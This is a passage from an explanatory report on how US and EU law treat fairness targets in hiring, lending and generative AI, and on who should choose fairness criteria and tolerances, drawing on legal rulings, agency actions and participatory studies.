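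On December 8, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* lists the four-fifths rule among the standards removed. The eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, also includes the guidelines in its rules for federal contractors, and an EEOC vote doesn't by itself repeal that copy. Workers who sue can still offer the ratio as evidence, but they can no longer cite the EEOC's endorsement of it.

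### The 1991 ban on adjusting test results

In the 1980s, public employment offices often converted scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group. A Black applicant who outscored 60% of Black test takers and a white applicant who outscored 60% of white test takers received the same percentile score. An employer that took everyone above that score would select 40% of each group. This is the same procedure as setting group cutoffs for demographic parity.

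In 1991, Congress made it illegal for employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores for" them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). The ban makes no exception for good motives. It therefore rules out Hardt's group cutoffs in hiring wherever a model's score counts as an employment-related test, as a résumé-screening score plausibly does.

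The ban covers referring candidates as well as selecting them, so it could apply to LinkedIn's re-ranking by gender. That may depend on whether the score behind a search result is a "test". The ban doesn't apply to loans, but a lender that set separate cutoffs by race would be committing ordinary disparate treatment.

### Does constrained training escape the ban?

Constrained training can keep group labels out of the finished model, so that every applicant faces the same formula and cutoff. Scholars disagree about whether this is enough to satisfy the law.

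The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment. Kim reasons that nobody has a right to be judged by a particular model, so an employer that improves its model before using it takes nothing away from anyone. *Ricci* gives this some support, because the Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam but accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to all races. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), is more willing to describe fairness constraints as race-conscious, but concludes that voluntary ones should survive both *Ricci* and the 1991 ban.

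The legal case against constrained models starts from Lipton's point that they can use proxies to produce the same effect as group cutoffs. A court could then decide that the employer had indirectly altered test results on the basis of race. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the finished model uses race.

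The Office states this claim more confidently than its support justifies. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights case about government action, and on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions to a Virginia high school. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, where a worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact. Under the Office's claim, an employer that looked for such a practice and adopted it because it had less impact would seem to have the forbidden purpose.

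Kim's argument is strongest when the constraint fixes a demonstrable error, such as the overestimates of women's credit risk that Coots and colleagues found. The employer or lender can then defend the change as making the model more accurate. The argument is weaker when the constraint only moves approvals toward a chosen share, because applicants who lose a place as a result, like some in Lipton's admissions test, would be the likely plaintiffs.

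### The 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by considering applicants' race. The ruling is based on the Constitution's equal protection clause and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. It therefore applies directly to public bodies and most colleges, but only by analogy to private employers and lenders.

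Three parts of the Court's reasoning matter for target distributions. The Court treated college places as a fixed supply, so that giving one applicant an advantage because of race disadvantages another. It also called categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" imprecise, although any racial target has to use categories. Finally, it treated stable output distributions as evidence of a hidden target. It cited, for example, Black students' share of those Harvard admitted, which stayed between 10.0% and 11.7% for the classes of 2009 to 2018.

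An engineer who writes down a racial target with a tolerance of two points creates much more direct evidence than that. The ruling doesn't forbid measuring outcomes, though, and it doesn't cover invented people, who aren't applying for anything.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). The order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and told the attorney general to start repealing the related Title VI regulations (Holland & Knight, *Executive Order*, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that the doctrine forces organizations to rebalance outcomes by race. *Trump's Executive Order*,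 from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, replies that the order misunderstands the law and objects that it pushes agencies to ask courts to lift existing decrees.

Agencies have since carried out much of this program:

- The Justice Department rescinded parts of its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.
- The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same for schools in July.
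- In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its reason, which is that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.
- The health department has also ended the use of disparate impact under Title VI, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

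For lenders, the main change is at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau has given up enforcing disparate impact, according to the headline of Berry's (2026) *American Banker* article, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. It has also rolled back its fair-lending rule. It then withdrew its 2020 advice on offering special credit programs to underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

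For employers, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026. It keeps disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well, including on cost. Three weeks later, the EEOC withdrew two older documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Both covered voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

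Title VII remains in force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain. An employer with a ratio of 0.53 now faces little risk from federal agencies, but its rejected applicants can still sue.

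The EEOC has also made gaps harder for outsiders to see. On December 8, it voted 2–1 to stop requiring annual workforce reports from employers with at least 100 workers. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports pressure companies into illegal quotas. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, cited a case against a waste company whose reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026) says large companies will probably keep collecting the data, partly because California, Illinois and other states require similar reports.

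Collecting data on workers' race is still lawful. But in an interview for NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), Lucas said a decision is unlawful if such data motivated it even in part, and gave the example of companies that paid hiring managers to meet diversity targets.

### Generated people and federal contracts

Discrimination law mostly doesn't cover a picture of an imaginary chief executive, because nobody is refused a job. The US government has instead used its purchasing power. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order was partly a response to pictures like Gemini's Vikings, and its list of what counts as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in AI includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual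 representation in model outputs".

The operative rule is narrower than that phrase, which on its own could cover almost every method for generative models described so far. Developers may not intentionally build ideological judgments into outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, without revealing model weights. Developers are therefore much safer letting users choose the target, as in Nizam and Davis's system, or publishing it, than hiding an instruction to diversify pictures.

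The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, turns the order into contract terms. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum sets no numerical test of neutrality, so a vendor can't prove compliance by matching census or workforce figures. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order defines language models as those that answer in natural language, so it is unclear how far the order covers a separate image generator. The order doesn't regulate sales to buyers other than the federal government.

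### State and city laws

New York City requires measurement but sets no target. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor computes the same ratio the four-fifths rule uses. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median.

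The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.53 and keep using the tool. But the audit must cover combinations of sex and race as well as each separately. This would reveal the disparity in the lending rule from Kearns's example, which has a ratio of 1 for sex and for race but 0 for two of the four combinations.

Illinois regulates results more directly. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or use ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. Only the general rule against discriminatory effects covers other proxies.

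Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of AI in important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The term included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The act exempted a company's own testing for bias and the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. That exemption applies only to Colorado's act, so it doesn't protect a company from Title VII. In 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026. They may have amended it since.

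State laws also face federal opposition. In the April 2025 order, the president told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, and in a second order in December 2025 he criticized Colorado's act by name. An executive order can't strike down a state law, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

### The European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths threshold.

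EU law permits some preferences for an underrepresented group. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men because a man could still be chosen if his individual circumstances favored him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex. Separate score cutoffs for each group in hiring look more like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, since they pass over higher-scoring candidates.

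The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to correct them. The act doesn't name a fairness criterion or a tolerance.

Finding such biases often requires data that EU privacy law restricts, such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the act, as passed in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use this data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also record why they needed the restricted data, secure it, restrict and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the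 bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so a lender can study its gender gap under the ordinary privacy rules.

The permission covers finding and fixing bias, but not giving a finished model each applicant's ethnicity for use in decisions. It therefore suits constrained training much better than group cutoffs, which require knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made.

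According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's original proposal would also have extended the permission to use sensitive data to providers and users of other AI systems, under similar safeguards. That would matter most to developers of image generators, which are not usually high-risk. These developers need to check the adopted wording before relying on the permission. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in the meantime, so a biased hiring model can be unlawful before the high-risk duties begin.

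### Which methods are safe

The entries below are judgments about legal risk in December 2026, and several of them could change with one court decision.

| Regime | Safe | Doubtful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring (Title VII) | Measuring selection rates; dropping inputs that have nothing to do with the job | Constrained training with hidden labels; re-ranking candidates by gender | Separate cutoffs or adjusted test scores by race or sex |
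| US lending | Measuring gaps with estimated group membership; correcting inaccurate risk scores without using race or sex | Constrained training toward a chosen approval rate; special credit programs | Separate cutoffs by race or sex in ordinary lending |
| Federal purchases of language models | Targets that users choose or can easily read about | Hidden rules that change the race or gender of generated people | Nothing outright, but a vendor can lose its contract |
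| New York City hiring tools | Any otherwise lawful method, with a published yearly audit | Tools that only partly automate a decision, which the law may not cover | Using a covered tool without an audit |
| Illinois hiring | Testing for unequal effects | Inputs that act as proxies, other than ZIP codes | ZIP codes as a proxy; AI with discriminatory effects |
| EU hiring and lending | Measuring gaps by sex or age under ordinary privacy rules; using sensitive data to correct high-risk systems, with the required safeguards | Constrained training toward a fixed share; preferences between equally qualified candidates | Automatic preference for less qualified job candidates because of sex |

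## Who should choose the standard and the numbers

The laws on hiring and lending leave much of a target open. The EU's AI Act names no fairness criterion, and New York City makes employers publish a ratio without saying how high it must be. Someone still has to choose the criterion (what to compare, such as approval rates or error rates), the target values (the rates or shares to aim for) and the tolerance. Often these are different people:

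| Case | Who chose the criterion | Who chose the target values | Who chose the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring under the 1978 guidelines | Four federal agencies | The agencies wanted equal rates; each employer decided how many to hire | The agencies (a ratio of 0.80) |
| New York City hiring tools | The city | Nobody | Nobody |
| Meta's housing ads | Meta and the Justice Department | Nobody directly: they follow from the eligible audience, which advertisers help define | Meta and the Justice Department |
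| LinkedIn's candidate search | LinkedIn | Nobody directly: they follow from the recruiter's search | LinkedIn |
| Nizam and Davis's image system | Its designers | The user, or a language model | Nobody |

Whoever makes one of these choices can undermine the others. If a legislature required equal approval rates, a lender that disliked the rule could comply by approving only 2% of each group. If the lender also set the tolerance, it could allow a gap of 40 percentage points between groups. Letting someone set the numbers therefore needs its own justification, even if there is a good argument for letting them choose the standard.

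### Developers

Developers know what data exist, how accurate a model is and which criteria can't all be met at once. They also have to set a default before anyone uses the system. Curto and Comim (2023) add in *Fairness* that the company behind a system is responsible for the values it embodies.

Knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone the right to decide how it treats other people. Developers may also see fairness differently from domain experts. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of lending in which data scientists preferred comparisons between groups, while domain experts focused on how individuals were treated.

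The objection goes deeper in Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They argue that the leading criteria accept the owner's goal and only check whether the owner pursues it evenly. Suppose an employer hires people (W = 1) to maximize

E[W × (M − c)]

where M is whatever the employer values in a worker, such as productivity, and c is the wage. Equal precision requires the average M of those hired to be the same in each group. If M is either 0 or 1, c lies between the two and the employer can predict M perfectly, it hires exactly the people with M = 1. The average is then 1 in every group, so the employer passes automatically, however unequal its workforce is and whatever made M differ between groups.

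Whoever defines M decides much of the outcome before anyone picks a criterion. A lender could define a good borrower as one who repays, or as one who pays the most in interest and late fees. The lender could satisfy the same fairness formula under either definition, yet lend to very different people.

Kasy and Abebe propose working backward from a system's decisions to the weights that would justify them. In a simplified version, a lender that approves people in group A with a 60% chance of repaying, but requires 72% in group B, acts as if a repaid loan in A were worth 1.2 times as much as one in B. An outsider can then ask the lender to defend that number, even though the lender may never have intended the preference.

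Developers can reply that they don't need a mandate if they can justify their choices to the people affected. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) examines what such a justification would require. A bank is accountable to a rejected applicant if it owes the applicant reasons and may face a penalty when those reasons are inadequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank decides what counts as adequate, but if the applicant decides, even the most accurate and responsible system could fail because one person has unusual standards.

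Binns's answer is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that rules binding everyone need reasons that all reasonable people could accept. A bank, for example, could justify its standard by appealing to equality of opportunity, but not to a religious doctrine. This would rule out some bad justifications, but it probably wouldn't settle the hardest choices, because defenders of equal opportunity and of demographic parity can both appeal to widely shared ideas of equality.

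Applicants also have to be able to judge the reasons they get. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines two common ways of explaining government algorithms: disclosing how they work and telling people what would have changed their result. Pamuk argues that both promise to empower individuals but create problematic dependence, and favors explanations designed to help the public scrutinize those in power.

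### Users

If someone wants ten pictures of doctors for a private project, it's hard to see why anyone else should choose the mix. Nizam and Davis's system reflects this view, and its record of each target lets other people see and criticize the choice.

Users may choose biased targets, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on whose values AI should follow, gives several reasons not to treat preferences as authoritative. People sometimes want to restrict or harm others. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has always had few opportunities may ask for less than they deserve.

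A company could set outer limits and let users choose within them. This seems reasonable for private pictures, where a bad choice harms few people, but the company still chooses the limits and the default for users who choose nothing. The argument for user choice fails in lending, because the user of a credit model is the lender, not the applicant, who has the most at stake.

### Legislatures and regulators

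An elected legislature has a mandate that companies lack, and it can bind unwilling companies. The usual objection is that it acts slowly. Wong adds in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that existing discrimination law covers familiar characteristics such as race and gender, while algorithms can find new patterns to discriminate by. A standard based only on existing law will therefore tend to be conservative.

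Regulators can change policy when political control changes, as the EEOC did with the four-fifths rule. Only Congress can repeal Title VII, which suggests putting the most important protections in statutes. But a mistaken number stays in place longer when the rule is hard to change, so a legislature has good reason to leave exact tolerances to someone who can revise them more easily.

A majority can also support something oppressive. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* denies that governing a territory is enough to give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, and considers human rights as a possible global minimum. Rights against harm have wide support but often give little guidance, and rights to goods such as health care, which give more guidance, have less support. A lender could not use either kind to decide whether a five-point gap in approvals is acceptable.

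### The people affected

Wong bases the case for including those affected on two principles. Moral philosophers have long argued that imposing a serious risk on people without their consent is generally wrong. Democratic theorists hold that people whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it, directly or through representatives. Both principles apply because choosing a criterion favors some interests over others. For example, a judge mainly wants high-risk ratings to be correct, while a defendant who wouldn't reoffend mainly wants not to be rated high-risk.

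Affected people may also notice things that developers overlook. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 lay people which features a credit model shouldn't discriminate on, and 15 named whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Discrimination law doesn't protect people without telephones, and researchers who use the same data usually check only age, gender and foreign-worker status.

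The main difficulty is that affected people disagree. A rule for pretrial release affects defendants, but also anyone whom a released defendant might attack. If each of them had a veto, no rule would survive. Wong doesn't ask for unanimity, and instead adapts four conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care:

1. The decision maker publishes the choice and the reasons for it. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language who gains and who loses.
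2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
3. People can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
4. A public regulator enforces the first three conditions.

Critics of the second condition object that "fair-minded" has no clear definition. Wong leans toward Gabriele Badano's replacement, which favors the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. Suppose three groups rate one rule 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, but Badano's test favors the second because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 2. The test protects people with a lot to lose, but only if someone can compare how strongly different groups object.

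The other difficulty is the developer's influence over the process. Curto and Comim want stakeholders to be able to conclude that a system shouldn't exist, but they have the developer identify the stakeholders. A company could easily invite people who are likely to agree with it. At the time of writing, Curto and Comim had not yet tested their process in case studies.

Asking for a "representative" panel doesn't fully settle who should be on it. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that the word can mean typical, proportionate to the population, or inclusive of everyone relevant. These meanings produce different panels. For example, if 18 people are drawn at random, a group that makes up 3% of the population will be missing 58% of the time. Reserving one of the 18 seats for the group guarantees it a voice but gives it nearly twice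 its proportionate share of the votes.

### Choosing no target

If everyone who might choose a target has doubtful authority to do so, perhaps nobody should choose one. A lender could apply the same cutoff to every applicant, and an image generator could follow its prompts and leave unspecified details to chance. This would avoid imposing one contested idea of fairness on people who reject it.

The system still has an objective that somebody picked, as Kasy and Abebe argue, and its outputs still form a pattern. Defenders can answer that causing a pattern is different from aiming at it. The distinction matters in ordinary morality, and US law relies on it to separate disparate impact from disparate treatment.

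This answer is weaker once a developer knows about the pattern and could easily change it. OpenAI may not have planned for DALL-E to draw only men as hospital chief executives, but a company that sees that result and leaves it alone has made a decision and should be able to give reasons for it. Having no target is easiest to defend when users can readily ask for something else and the output isn't used to make decisions about real people.

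### What people chose when researchers asked

Luo and colleagues' *EARN Fairness* recruited 18 people with no background in AI to assess a credit-rating model that used a well-known research data set of 1,000 German borrowers. Each person had an hour-long individual session to explore eight fairness criteria with an interactive tool, rank three of them and set tolerances. The researchers then formed three teams of six, splitting up people with similar preferences, and asked each team to agree unanimously on a standard.

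Nobody ranked demographic parity first. The favorites were:

- conditional statistical parity (seven people), which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as having the same type of job
- counterfactual fairness (six), which requires the same decision for a person if a feature such as gender were different and everything else stayed the same
- consistency (five), which requires similar decisions for similar people

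Two people ranked the last two criteria equally. The tolerated gap between groups also varied, from 0 to 30 percentage points. Ten of the 18 people would have accepted a seven-point gap, and eight would not.

All three teams reached agreement, although one person missed the session. The first team narrowed the list by majority vote and settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. In the second team, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. Voting also failed, and the team then combined three criteria. Two people dominated the debate in the third team, which put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

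The agreements are less impressive than they sound, because each team resolved its conflict by including criteria from both sides. The teams didn't have to agree on tolerances or check whether a model could meet all their criteria at once. The study also used a research data set, so the results didn't change any lender's decisions.

The popularity of counterfactual fairness is also a reason for caution, because the test can miss large gaps between groups. As the tool presented it, the test changes only one entry in a person's record. The invented lender that used only postcodes would pass despite its 80-point gap in approvals, because changing an applicant's group would never change its decision. One participant pointed out a similar problem with conditional statistical parity, since features such as employment and credit history can depend on age.

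The 2026 study gave people more control. Luo and colleagues had 30 people work individually with a researcher present, and analyzed the 26 who judged the model by its results. The other four cared about which inputs it should use. Each person chose the features to protect, matched them with criteria and set a tolerance for each pair. They picked six features on average, and 20 of the 26 used different criteria for different features. Again, nobody chose demographic parity. In 28 of the 128 pairings, people designed their own criterion, usually by combining existing ones.

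Participants set strict tolerances. Their average for equalized odds between foreign and other workers was 3.2%, compared with the 10% or 20% that Luo and colleagues describe as common practice. But participants didn't have to live with the consequences of a strict limit, such as fewer loans or more defaults. The researchers didn't try to get participants to agree with each other, and the prototype couldn't turn the custom criteria into working formulas. This study didn't change a deployed system either.

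Checking a strict tolerance also requires a lot of data. The test set in the 2025 study had 200 applicants. Even with applicants split evenly into two groups, the margin of error for a gap between rates near 50% would have been about 14 points. That is wider than the tolerance that 14 of the 18 participants chose, so the test set was too small to confirm that a model met it. Lay people can decide how much inequality is acceptable, but they need a statistician to tell them how much data checking it would take.

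Luo and colleagues also describe a study by Cheng and colleagues (2021), who used an interface and interviews to ask people about software that predicts the risk of child maltreatment. Some participants preferred equalized odds and others demographic parity. Offered three group criteria, they tended to keep the same preference across protected features, unlike most people in the 2026 credit study. The difference may come from the topic or from the number of criteria offered.

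### Inferring a standard from pairs of choices

Nine of the 26 people in the 2026 study said understanding the criteria took considerable time and effort. Metric elicitation avoids this by showing people pairs of outcomes and inferring a formula from their choices.

Suppose a person dislikes both wrong decisions and gaps between groups, and ranks models by

(1 − w) × error rate + w × gap

where a lower score is better and w, between 0 and 1, is how much the gap matters. The researcher doesn't know w. The first question offers model X, with 10% errors and a 20-point gap, or model Y, with 20% errors and a 10-point gap. Choosing Y means that w is above 0.5. The next question compares X with a model that has 25% errors and a 15-point gap. Someone who still prefers the alternative accepts 15 more points of error to remove five points of the gap, so w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining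 range, and seven answers locate w to within 0.01.

This works only if the formula describes how the person thinks. Someone who would never accept a gap above ten points, whatever the gain in accuracy, has a tolerance that no single value of w can express. Answers may also be inconsistent or depend on how the researcher words the choice, a problem that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises for all attempts to add up preferences. Luo and colleagues object that indirect methods hide the criteria from the people choosing, who then can't tell whether the result reflects their views.

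After learning what each person wants, someone has to combine the answers. WeBuildAI, a project on distributing donated food fairly, used Borda voting, in which each option earns points according to its place in every voter's ranking. Luo and colleagues tried a similar count with their 18 participants, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity came first with 36 points, consistency second with 23 and counterfactual fairness third with 21, although counterfactual fairness had more first choices than consistency. The voting rule therefore affects the result, so someone also has to decide which rule to use.

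Majority voting sometimes produces no winner. Suppose a third of voters rank parity above equal opportunity above a single cutoff, a third rank equal opportunity above a single cutoff above parity, and a third rank a single cutoff above parity above equal opportunity. Two-thirds then prefer parity to equal opportunity, two-thirds prefer equal opportunity to a single cutoff, and two-thirds prefer a single cutoff to parity.

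Wong makes a different objection, that voting adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or respond to other people's. The evidence from the team sessions is mixed. Discussion helped some people understand the criteria better, but it made people in the second team more fixed in their positions.

### Political balance in chatbot answers

Political balance is a test case for these arguments because nearly everyone who might set the target has a stake in it. In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. It checked for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. The next month, Anthropic published a test that gives a model the same task from opposing political positions, such as arguing for and against a policy, and compares the two answers.

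Both tests mainly check for equal treatment of people on different sides, which is only one possible meaning of balance. A chatbot that mirrored public opinion would favor the more popular side of a dispute more often. One that passed a test of equal treatment would argue equally well for either side on request. One that followed the evidence might do neither if the dispute depended on a false factual claim.

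Even people who accept equal treatment can disagree about which positions count as opposites, and about how much shorter or weaker one answer may be before the difference counts as bias. Pairing Democratic with Republican views, for example, leaves out people who hold neither and makes little sense in most countries outside the United States. When a company tests its own chatbot, it makes all of these choices and also grades the answers.

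The US government contests the companies' authority through its 2025 order on ideological neutrality in the models it buys. The government has a mandate, but it is also an interested party, because the officials who would judge neutrality belong to one political side. Letting users choose avoids this conflict of interest but brings back the problem of chatbots that agree with whoever is asking.

Equal treatment is probably the easiest default to defend by Binns's standard, since people can accept it without agreeing on any policy. But it needs an exception for settled facts, and people will dispute where that exception applies. Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that interested groups assemble their own tests, which would help here. Political parties and advocacy groups could publish the questions on which they expect unfair treatment, and readers could see which tests a chatbot failed.

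### Where people actually disagree

Part of the dispute is whether fairness has a correct answer that experts could find. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* argues that no moral theory now available is likely to contain the whole truth. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone of it with evidence and reasoning, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Some questions still have answers that don't depend on opinion. If a model overestimates women's risk of default, an expert can show that it is wrong, and if two fairness criteria are incompatible, a vote can't change that.

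John Rawls's veil of ignorance is one attempt to find a fair answer without a complete moral theory, by considering what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. In the earlier example of a lender with 60 loans and 200 applicants, someone who doesn't know their group has a 30% chance of a loan whether or not the lender enforces parity. Without parity, the chance is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, so someone worried about ending up in the worse-off group would choose parity. But parity also doubles the expected defaults in group B, from four to eight. If defaulting is worse than being refused, the same person might prefer ranking by score, so even people who can't favor themselves still have to decide which outcome is worst.

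People also disagree about whether those affected must consent, or at least take part. Binns's standard requires reasons that reasonable people could accept, and a company could try to work out such reasons without consulting anyone. Wong wants an actual exchange of reasons, partly because decision makers learn from the people their systems harm. For Wong, a study like *EARN Fairness* shows on a small scale how to make the choice legitimately. Someone who thinks good reasons are enough would treat the same study as useful evidence about public opinion, and could overrule it.

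The last disagreement is about whether one standard has to bind everyone. Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that different groups' tests may be incompatible, and call a system fair only with respect to a particular collection of tests. Developers of an image generator can accommodate incompatible tests by giving different users different targets, but a court can't, because it must either release or detain each defendant. Lending falls in between, because an applicant refused by one lender can try another that uses a different standard, unless all the lenders rent the same model. The case for a common standard, and for a public body to set it, is therefore strongest where people can't turn to another decision-maker.
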